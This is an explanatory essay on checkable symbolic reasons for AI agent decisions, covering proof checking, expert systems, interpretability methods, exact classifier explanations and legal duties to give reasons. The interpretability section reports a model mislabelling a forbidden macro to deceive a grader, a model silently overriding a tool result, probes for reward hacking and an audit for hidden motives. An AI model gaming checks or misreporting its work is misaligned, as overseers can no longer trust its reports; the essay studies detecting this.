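# Generating symbolic reasons for AI decisions that can be checked against encoded rules

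## What it means to give a reason that can be checked

A checkable reason explicitly states the facts, rules and steps from which a program can confirm that an action complies with a set of rules. Such reasons are useful for AI agents, which are programs that send payments, change records or run commands on someone's behalf. Most agents today are built around a large language model. An organisation that deploys an agent usually already has rules for the work in a policy manual, a contract or a statute. It can translate those rules into a formal language from which a program can work out their consequences. It can then require the agent to give a reason for every proposed action, use a second program to check that reason against the encoded rules, and block the action if the check fails.

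The approach draws on two older lines of work. Automated reasoning, a field between logic and computer science, supplied programs that find proofs and programs that check them. Expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1970s and 1980s, were the first software that could show users which rules led to a piece of advice.

### A refund

An online shop lets an AI agent handle returns. A customer asks for a refund on some software, and the agent proposes to grant it. The shop has three rules. Rule 1 allows refunds within 30 days. Rule 2 bars refunds for opened software. Rule 3 allows refunds for opened software if it is defective. The order is 17 days old, the customer has opened the package, and the software is defective.

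This is what goes in, in a form that a program can use:

- Rule 1: if Days ≤ 30 and not Barred, then Permitted.
- Rule 2: if Opened and not Defective, then Barred.
- Rule 3: if Defective, then not Barred.
- Facts: Days = 17, Opened, Defective.
- Proposed action: refund the order, on condition that Permitted holds.

What comes out is a reason of four lines:

1. Defective (a fact in the order record).
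2. Not Barred (from line 1, by rule 3).
3. 17 ≤ 30 (from the fact Days = 17, by arithmetic).
4. Permitted (from lines 2 and 3, by rule 1).

The checker goes through the lines in order. It looks up each fact in the record and each rule in the shop's rule set, compares the rule's conditions with the lines above, and confirms that the last line is the condition for the proposed action. It does no searching and makes no judgement about customers or software. The check is the same whether a reasoning program derived the four lines from the rules or an untrusted language model guessed them. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, builds agents on this division of labour. The language model only proposes actions, and a small runtime, which can itself be formally checked, decides whether they take effect. Such designs descend from proof-carrying code, in which a program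 comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

The agent might instead have sent a bare verdict, "refund permitted". That may well be correct, but the shop can confirm it only by working the case out again. Or the agent might have sent a fluent paragraph, such as "We have reviewed this order carefully in line with our returns policy, including rule 3 on defective products, and are happy to approve a refund." This reads like a reason and cites a real rule, but it leaves out whether this product is defective and how old the order is. The agent could attach the same paragraph to an order 45 days old, whereas the four-line reason would fail on that order at line 3.

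### The logical vocabulary

A *premise* is a statement that an argument takes as given. The refund has six: three rules and three facts.

A set of statements is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes all of them true. The six premises are satisfiable because they are all true when Days is 17, Barred is false, and Opened, Defective and Permitted are true. Logicians call such an assignment a model, which is unrelated to a language model.

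Satisfiability matters because rules copied directly from a manual can contradict each other. Suppose the shop had encoded rule 2 as it stands in the manual: if Opened, then Barred. For an opened and defective product, rule 2 would yield Barred and rule 3 would yield not Barred, and no assignment can make both true. The encoded rule 2 therefore includes "and not Defective". Formal languages also have other ways to handle exceptions and priorities between rules.

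Such a clash affects every conclusion because of how logicians define *entailment*. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true. If the premises can never all be true together, this condition holds trivially for any conclusion, so they entail both that the shop may refund the order and that it may not. Anyone who relies on entailment should therefore first check that the premises are satisfiable.

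Entailment can be checked as a satisfiability question. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), describes the standard method, which is to assert the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion, then check whether they can all be true at once. For the refund, one adds "not Permitted" to the six premises. Rule 3 gives not Barred, and rule 1 then gives Permitted, which contradicts the added statement. No assignment of truth values makes all seven statements true, so the premises entail Permitted.

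A *counterexample* is an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If the fact Defective is removed from the record, there is a counterexample in which Defective is false, Barred is true and Permitted is false. All the remaining premises hold in this assignment, so the refund does not follow from them. The counterexample helps a human reader see which fact is missing. It does not show that the software works. In this kind of logic an unrecorded fact could be true or false, so the sensible next step for the shop may be to ask the customer.

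A *solver* is a program that searches for an assignment that makes a set of formulas true, or shows that none exists. The solvers that Barrett and colleagues describe handle arithmetic and other special subjects as well as plain yes-or-no statements, so they can check 17 ≤ 30 directly. They answer "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". "Unknown" is common enough to plan for, because a solver may hit a time limit or a class of problems that its method does not fully cover. An agent's gate has to treat that answer as a refusal.

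When a query is unsatisfiable, many solvers can also return an *unsat core*, a subset of the statements that already contradict one another. For the refund, the core can shrink to rules 1 and 3, Days = 17, Defective, and the negated conclusion, leaving out rule 2 and the opened package. The proof is correct and complete without them, but it may surprise a shop manager, who would first ask about rule 2 because it made the case look doubtful.

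A *proof* is a sequence of steps from premises to conclusion, each following a fixed rule of inference; the four lines above are one. A *checker* confirms each step of a proof that someone else supplies. Barbosa (2023) notes in *Better SMT proofs for certifying compliance and correctness* that solvers are large and complex programs, and that trusting their answers means assuming no bug in them leads to a wrong result. If the solver also emits a proof, the shop has to trust the checker, which is much smaller, instead of the solver's code.

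### Why checking is usually easier than finding

A program has to search to find a proof. With 100 yes-or-no statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or more than 10³⁰. Good solvers use elaborate heuristics to skip nearly all of them, but they still fail on some problems. Barrett and colleagues recall that David Hilbert asked in 1928 for a general mechanical method to decide whether a conclusion follows from given assumptions, and that Church and Turing each showed in 1936 that no such method can exist. A finished proof can still be checked mechanically, because it has a finite number of steps and the checker looks at each in turn.

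The same asymmetry appears outside logic. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that programs should routinely return evidence with each answer. The user supplies an input x, the program returns an output y and a witness w, and a checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is correct for x. Their first example is deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. A certifying program supports "yes" with a colouring, which anyone can check line by line, and "no" with a closed loop of odd length. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, so the last point would have the same colour as the first, to which it is joined. To check the answer, the user need not know how the program found the loop, or even that every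 network that can't be coloured this way contains one.

In the refund example, x is the set of rules and facts with the proposed action, y is "permitted", and w is the four-line reason. Besides a simple checker, McConnell and colleagues require that the user understand *why* the witness proves the answer. A program may be able to check a thousand-step proof that doesn't help the shop manager understand the decision.

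Some proofs are so large that checking them can take years of computing time, sometimes more than the search took. A failed check can also mean either that the answer is wrong or that only the witness is. If the agent cites rule 2 where it needed rule 3, the checker rejects the reason even though the customer is entitled to the money, because the agent has not shown that the refund complies. With three rules and six premises, a solver finds the proof at once, so speed doesn't justify a separate checker. The checker is useful because it is easier to trust, since a person can read a short program that does one thing, or even prove it correct.

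### The first programs that listed their rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and their treatment. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with WHY and added a HOW command.

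*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints rule 37, with the conditions it has already established and the one still open. Typing WHY again shows the higher goal that rule 37 serves. Typing HOW shows the grounds for an earlier finding. For one laboratory result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. MYCIN produces these explanations from a stored tree of its goals, which records the rules it tried for each goal and whether they succeeded.

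This reason is made of facts and rules, and it showed what the program had done because it came from the program's own record. Unlike the premises of the refund proof, its premises supported a conclusion without entailing it, because most of MYCIN's rules carried a number for the strength of the evidence, such as 0.8.

The sharpest criticism came from William Swartout, who worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* includes some of the program's traces. In one, the program set a reduction factor to 0.67 because the patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition, and added the condition to two lists. These steps are accurate, but they don't explain why a thyroid condition should lower the dose. Medical students and fellows who tried the program in 1979 asked this kind of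 question, such as why a temporary reduction was wanted, and Swartout had to answer it himself. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designers had used medical reasoning to write the rules but left it out of the program because the program ran well without it. Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the advising program from general medical facts and principles, and to keep a record of how it did so.

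Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives a clear example of a rule encoded without its justification. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but its rule base did not include the reasons, which are that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, so the gap seems less peculiar to software.

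Swartout called the missing part a justification, meaning an account of why the rules are reasonable. The word now often has a narrower sense, a reason offered to show that the rules permit or require an action. The refund proof is a justification only in this narrower sense. It shows that rules 1 and 3 permit the refund, but not why the shop chose 30 days. That is enough for routine cases, where the agent only has to apply the returns policy. It is less satisfactory when a customer has opened the box but never used the licence key, because the answer should then depend on the purpose of rule 2.

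### The links that must hold

A valid proof is only as trustworthy as what it depends on, so four things must be true before the shop can rely on a checked reason.

1. **The rules say what was meant.** If the managers wanted 30 days from delivery and the manual counts from the date of order, a perfect check enforces the wrong policy. Rules can also be silent where they should not be. When Koomullil tested a checked runtime on unsafe file operations planted in a sandbox, it blocked 67% of them, against 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through because the encoded conditions did not cover them.

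2. **The translation is right.** "Within 30 days" might become Days < 30, or rule 2 might never reach the formal version at all. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking reasoning models as they work, takes a real policy sentence from a retail benchmark: for cancelled orders, refund only to the original payment source. A language model first writes a formal specification of the rule, then a checking program in the proof language Lean, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not reach back to the English sentence. In the agent framework *PRIME* (2026), likewise, validation covers the structure of the rule program and leaves open whether its rules are correct.

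3. **The facts are true.** The checker finds "Defective" in the order record. Perhaps a technician tested the software, or perhaps the customer ticked a box. The proof is the same either way.

4. **The proof is valid.** Each step follows from the ones before it, and the last step licenses this action on this order. This is the link that the checker secures.

Koomullil separates *computational* verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs, from *semantic* verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. A checked reason provides computational verification. Koomullil argues that this limit is acceptable because the remaining assumptions are named, so an auditor can inspect them and reject any that look weak. That defence is fair if someone does inspect them.

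All four links can hold even if the stated reason is not causally faithful, meaning that it is not what actually produced the decision. The agent may have decided on the refund because the customer threatened a bad review, and only then assembled the four lines. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, requires an explanation to give genuine insight into why the agent acted, which rules out a plausible story made up afterward. The refund still complies with the rules, and the checker would still block a refund for the next customer who made such a threat if their order was 45 days old. But if the agent proposed permitted refunds only to customers who made threats, the checker would not detect it.

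## How a justification differs from an explanation of a neural network

When an agent grants a permitted refund because the customer threatened a bad review, the shop needs to find out both whether the policy allowed the refund and why the agent granted it. The four-line proof settles the first question but may not help with the second. Engineers have built tools for the second question that examine the network itself, usually after the decision. Philosophers of action separated the two questions long before anyone applied them to software.

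### Three kinds of reason

A *normative* reason counts in favour of an act. A *motivating* reason is a consideration that the person took to favour the act and acted on. An *explanatory* reason explains why the act happened, whether or not it justified the act or motivated the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the first two with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may help reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. That may also be the government's motivating reason, or the government may introduce the tax because some ministers have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks, but children benefit equally in either case.

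Mistaken beliefs show why a third kind of reason is needed. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, so there is no normative reason for it. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which never happened. The explanatory reason is the fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, notes that philosophers still often class motivating and explanatory reasons together.

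A checkable reason is a limited kind of normative reason. Norms can be moral, legal, prudential or matters of etiquette, and a returns policy is one set among many. A single normative reason also usually favours an act only to some extent. You have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but also a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. The shop's managers weighed the competing reasons in advance when they wrote their returns policy, which bars returns of opened software unless it is defective. The proof shows the result of that weighing and leaves out anything the managers never considered.

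Philosophers also disagree about whether a false belief can supply a normative reason. In a much-discussed case, Sam orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he does, because he reasonably believes it is a gin and tonic. If a technician wrongly recorded the software as defective, a check against the order record would accept the defect as a reason, in line with the perspectivist view.

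A post-hoc explanation is an account, made after a decision, of what in the input or the network produced it. It supplies an explanatory reason. It is harder to say whether AI systems also have motivating reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* leaves open whether explainable AI should follow theories of motivating or of explanatory reasons, and denies that looking at a system's internal architecture reveals what its states are about. The shop doesn't need to settle this question, because it wants to know what made the difference between approval and refusal, and an explanatory reason is enough for that.

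In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) apply the distinction to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. They point out that such an agent can justify a decision only by the fact that it maximised the reward. That fact may explain the decision well, but it gives nobody a reason to think the decision was right. They also describe a standard that applies to how someone responds to a situation, rather than to the act alone. A person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying meets this standard, but a person who donates because most doctors have brown eyes fails it, as does the refund granted under threat, even though the charity receives the same money from both donors.

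The terms cause some confusion because AI researchers and ethicists use them differently. According to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), AI researchers commonly treat a justification as a type of explanation that spells out the rationale for each inferential step. In ethics, an explanation gives reasons why something happened, and a justification gives reasons why it is good that it happened. The refund proof is a justification in the AI sense, but it is one in the ethical sense only to the extent that the shop's policy is good.

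### What the post-hoc methods deliver

Suppose the shop had trained a neural network on its staff's past decisions instead of encoding the policy. Unknown to the managers, the network has learned to approve a refund if the customer threatens a bad review, or if the order is recent and the product is defective. A customer with a recent order and a defective product threatens a bad review, and the network approves the refund.

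*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the network for inputs close to the original. Other methods use the Shapley value from game theory. They add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each feature with the average change in output from adding it. This refund has three features, which can be added in six orders. Adding the threat turns refusal into approval in four of them, and adding the recent date or the defect does so in one each, so the threat's share is 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each.

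These shares correctly identify the threat as the main influence. But a different network, which approves a refund only if there is a threat *and* the order is either recent or defective, would also have shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the same customer. A threat is enough by itself to get a refund from the first network, while for the second it is necessary but not enough. The managers would want to know which network they have, but they can't tell from these shares.

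A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept in a network's activations, the lists of numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for cases where a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and its probes can detect it in real time. A similar probe could alert the shop whenever its network registers a threat. But a probe detects only the concept it was trained to find, and a high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network used it. Some newer techniques don't require choosing a concept beforehand. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one that reads out whatever concepts a language model represents at its intermediate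 layers.

Work on *circuits* tries to trace how information inside a network leads to its output. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks activations down into features, many of which a person can recognise. They then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before it called the tool, outweighed the feature for "ends in 92" from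 the tool's output, so the answer did not come from the tool the user had asked for.

The method named in that paper's title produces the most readable output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The pair's score is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep the text readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

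The researchers edited some of the descriptions to test whether they were related to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet to complete, and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the descriptions to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. In about half the attempts, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is causal evidence that the descriptions are related to the model's behavior, though it is patchy.

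In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true in its script. Its written output contained no sign of why. The text descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead the grader. A program that checks the script for macros would catch the violation without these descriptions, but it would not reveal that the false label was there to deceive.

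The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes, especially themes that recur from one word to the next. Made-up motives are much harder to catch than made-up phrases, which can be checked against the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a game in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with text descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

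Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a complete account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic bases monitors on them for models in use, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so reading what they write catches less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

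*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines one reason why nobody can yet read a network like a program. A network has to pass many more features through a channel than the channel has dimensions. As a result, strong connections can join features that never occur together in practice, which suggests a function that does not exist. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more hopeful. It proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that an early image network looked tangled mostly because of its architecture and weak tools. If he is right, the shop may one day be able to read exactly how its network came to approve the refund, but it would still have to compare that explanation with the returns policy.

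### Exact reasons for a classifier

Logic can also explain some learned systems after the fact, without approximation. It does this by representing how a classifier maps inputs to decisions, regardless of what happens inside it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that uses three medical tests to compute the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if that probability is at least 0.90. Each test has two possible results, so there are only eight combinations, and a logical formula can state which of them get a yes without referring to the probabilities. For larger classifiers, a program compiles the formula without listing every case.

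Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, explain their definitions with a classifier for college admissions. It looks at whether an applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is a first-time applicant (F), has a high grade average (G) and has work experience (W). It admits exactly those applicants who satisfy

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words, an applicant must have passed the exam and must also have applied before, have good grades or have worked.

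A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the applicant's own characteristics that fixes the decision. Every applicant who shares those characteristics gets the same decision, and the guarantee fails if any one of them is dropped. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has a low grade average and has worked. The classifier admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons:

- he passed the exam and has applied before (E, ¬F);
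- he passed the exam and has work experience (E, W).

The *complete reason* joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For Greg it is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), which covers every property of his that could have triggered admission and no others. Susan passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has high grades and has never worked. Her only sufficient reason is E ∧ G, so it is also her complete reason. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only in such cases. The classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has high grades, but the word can't be used this way for Greg, who has more than one sufficient reason.

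Darwiche and Hirth regard LIME as approximating sufficient reasons. An approximation can omit a characteristic that the decision needs or include one that it doesn't. Exact sufficient reasons distinguish the two refund networks, which the Shapley shares could not do. For the customer with the recent order, the defective product and the threat, the first network has two sufficient reasons: the threat alone, and the recent date together with the defect. The second network also has two: the threat with the recent date, and the threat with the defect.

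These sufficient reasons are symbolic, and a program can verify them, much like the checkable reasons an agent might give for a refund. They show only that the classifier would decide this way, not that the shop's rules allow the decision. "The customer threatened a bad review" can therefore be a sufficient reason for a refund even if the shop doesn't allow refunds on that ground.

A second admissions classifier makes the difference easier to see. It works like the first, except that coming from a rich hometown (R) counts as an alternative to good grades or work experience. Susan comes from a rich hometown, so she now has two sufficient reasons for admission, E with G and E with R. Her own admission is unbiased, because she would also get in from a poor town. But the reason E with R shows that the classifier treats other people unfairly. Passing the exam is not enough by itself, so hometown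 must decide the outcome for some applicants. These are first-time applicants who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience. Calling their treatment unfair depends on the premise that colleges should not admit people for their hometown. The classifier does not contain that premise, so someone has to supply it by listing hometown as a protected feature.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives an example of a biased decision. Luna passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits her, and all four sufficient reasons for the decision include her hometown. Under the classifier's formula, she would still be admitted if she had failed the exam, but not if her hometown were not rich. Darwiche and Ji also compute necessary reasons, which identify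 the smallest changes that could have led to a different decision. One of Luna's necessary reasons is her hometown alone, so the explanation is an exact account of a discriminatory decision.

If the shop has both its policy and its classifier as formulas, it can test the classifier against the policy. For each sufficient reason, a solver checks whether that reason and the encoded rules together entail that the refund is permitted. The recent date and the defect pass this test. The threat fails, and the solver can return a counterexample, such as a customer who makes the same threat over an order 45 days old. The shop would find this fault in the classifier even though the refund it examined was correct.

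This works only where a program can compile the classifier. Darwiche lists Bayesian networks, decision trees, random forests and some types of neural network. The method first divides numbers into intervals. In one of Darwiche's examples, a decision tree answers yes for a patient aged 42 with a body mass index of 28, and the complete reason only repeats the intervals that contain those values. A more recent notion, the *general reason*, is more informative: the patient is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. A clinic could compare that directly with its guidelines. A large language model that reads customers' emails has no short list of features, so exact reasons are more realistic for a component that the agent consults, such as a fraud score, than for the agent itself.

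### Four refunds

A refund can comply with the policy or violate it, whether or not the stated reason is causally faithful. The table gives an example of each combination. In each example, the agent approves a refund for defective software and states a reason.

| | The stated reason produced the decision | Something else produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The refund complies** | The order is 17 days old. The agent approves it because of the date and the defect, and cites both. | The order is 17 days old. The agent approves it because the customer threatened a bad review, and cites the date and the defect. |
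| **The refund does not comply** | The order is 45 days old. The agent approves it because of the threat, and says so. | The order is 45 days old. The agent approves it because of the threat, and states that the order is 17 days old. |

If the encoded rules and the order record are correct, a checker allows both refunds in the top row and blocks both in the bottom row, regardless of column. Post-hoc methods are meant to distinguish the columns, but except on compiled classifiers, their results are much less certain than the checker's results for the rows.

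The bottom left case may look odd, since the agent is open about breaking the rules, but *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (2018) notes that criminals can also explain their conduct plainly. The paper adds that one might also demand trustworthiness *in* explaining, meaning that the justification matches the actual decision process. The agent in the top right case fails that demand, but the shop cannot tell this from the single refund. It could test for the mismatch by running pairs of orders that differ only in whether the customer made a threat. It cannot rely on the agent to disclose the threat's influence, since studies of written reasoning have found that language models often leave out influences that changed their answers.

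The rows are enough for a shop that only wants to avoid paying money it does not owe. The shop also needs the columns if it has to treat customers equally or wants to predict what the agent will do on orders where the policy leaves the agent a choice.

### What the law requires

Legislators have imposed duties of both kinds. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants whom a lender turns down to the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Under the regulation, the lender cannot just tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against them.

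This is a duty to give explanatory reasons. Suppose a network rejects a loan applicant because of a short employment history, and a rule program finds that the applicant's debts would also have justified refusal. A notice that cites only the debts gives a valid justification but fails this duty. Conversely, the Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include marital status, so a notice that accurately gave marital status as the reason would meet the duty but prove that the refusal was illegal.

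Under administrative law, a public authority may act only within the powers the law gives it, so a justification of its decision starts with the legal basis. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an authority to set out the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. A benefits office could not meet such a duty by reporting that missing payslips contributed 0.4 to a risk score. It would have to name the provision that requires payslips and the facts that make it apply to the claimant.

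What produced the decision can still matter. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself relied on, so its lawyers cannot defend the order on new grounds later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found that the law allowed the Secretary of Commerce to add a citizenship question to the census. It still refused to let the decision stand on the reason he had given, to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, because the evidence showed that this reason was contrived. This is close to the top right case in the table, where an act is within the rules but the stated reason did not produce it.

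In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons contain this type of information. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or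 court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers many high-risk systems, including some that employers, lenders and benefits offices use. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so whether a person can invoke it also depends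 on when those rules take effect. The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. The phrase could cover the factors that a system scored, the legal rule that the organisation applied, or both.

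## Writing rules in a form a machine can reason with

A program can name the rule behind a decision by a shop or a benefits office only if someone has encoded the organization's rules. The refund rules in the first example were already encoded and partly repaired. Someone who starts from the three sentences in the shop's manual has to settle several questions that the manual leaves open.

### Three sentences and a contradiction

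The first decision is about vocabulary. Four items are enough here: the number Days and the yes-or-no statements Opened, Defective and Permitted. The most literal translation turns each sentence into a plain implication:

- Rule 1: if Days ≤ 30, then Permitted.
- Rule 2: if Opened, then not Permitted.
- Rule 3: if Opened and Defective, then Permitted.

For the 17-day-old order with opened and defective software, rule 1 gives Permitted and rule 2 gives not Permitted. Rule 3 doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it only gives Permitted again. A human reader takes rule 3 to cancel rule 2, but in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

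Contradictory premises entail every statement, and the proof takes only four lines. Take "the shop owes this customer a million euros":

1. Permitted (by rule 1).
2. Permitted, or the shop owes this customer a million euros (from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true).
3. Not Permitted (by rule 2).
4. The shop owes this customer a million euros (from lines 2 and 3, because one of the two statements in line 2 is true and it isn't the first).

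Every step is valid, so a checker would accept the proof. An agent could justify any payment on this order.

To find the problem, the shop has to use the solver to search for an order to which two rules with opposite conclusions both apply. For rules 1 and 2, the solver would immediately return something like an opened package on day 0. The clash affects every recent order for opened software, whether or not the product is defective. Testing whether the three rules are satisfiable would not reveal it, because a sealed box satisfies all three.

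### Exceptions and priorities

One repair, which the first example already applied to rule 2, is to write the exceptions into the rules:

- Barred if and only if Opened and not Defective.
- Permitted if and only if Days ≤ 30 and not Barred.

This also corrects a second fault. The literal rule 3 permits a refund for defective software on day 45. The managers meant it only to lift the bar on opened software, so the repaired version makes it an exception to rule 2 and keeps the 30-day limit. The repaired version also needs "if and only if", because the plain "if" in the first example lets a machine prove "not Barred" for defective software but not for a sealed box in working order, so it can't prove that the ordinary refund is allowed.

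Explicit exceptions become harder to maintain as a policy grows. If the shop stops refunding clearance items, someone has to find the definition of Barred and rewrite it. Statutes are even harder to maintain this way because their exceptions are often in different articles from the general rule, as noted in *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing legal software.

The alternative is to keep the rules separate and rank them. Rule 2 outranks rule 1, and rule 3 (with the 30-day limit added) outranks rule 2. For the opened and defective software, rule 3 defeats rule 2 and the customer gets the refund. Without the defect, only rules 1 and 2 apply, and rule 2 defeats rule 1. These are default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. Piazza and Sabatini's *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (2025) uses an example from Plato, in which one ought to return what one has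 borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The philosopher John Horty has linked such defaults to a theory of reasons.

If rules 1 and 2 are treated as defaults and not ranked, they produce two conflicting sets of conclusions, one with the refund permitted and one with it forbidden. Piazza and Sabatini accept any conclusion that appears in at least one such set, because a more sceptical policy would discard too many duties that might be genuine. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what they may owe, but not for a program that releases money, because it would approve the refund based on rule 1 alone. The shop should either rank its rules or accept only conclusions that appear in every set.

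Catala is a programming language for statutes, and it has ranked defaults built in. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) demonstrate the language on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts profit from the sale of a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. Paragraph (b) caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancels the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. Applying (a) alone therefore gives the wrong result in many cases. In a Catala file, each paragraph of the law is followed by the code that implements it, and the keyword "exception" marks a definition that overrides another.

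Catala finds a value by evaluating the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that rule's condition is true. If two or more apply, it stops with an error. For the refund, the general value of Barred is "no", the exception for opened software makes it "yes", and an exception to that exception makes it "no" again if the software is defective. Stopping with an error is better than using plain implications, which would let an agent prove anything at that point. Merigoux and colleagues treat the error as a sign that the programmer or the legislator has made a mistake.

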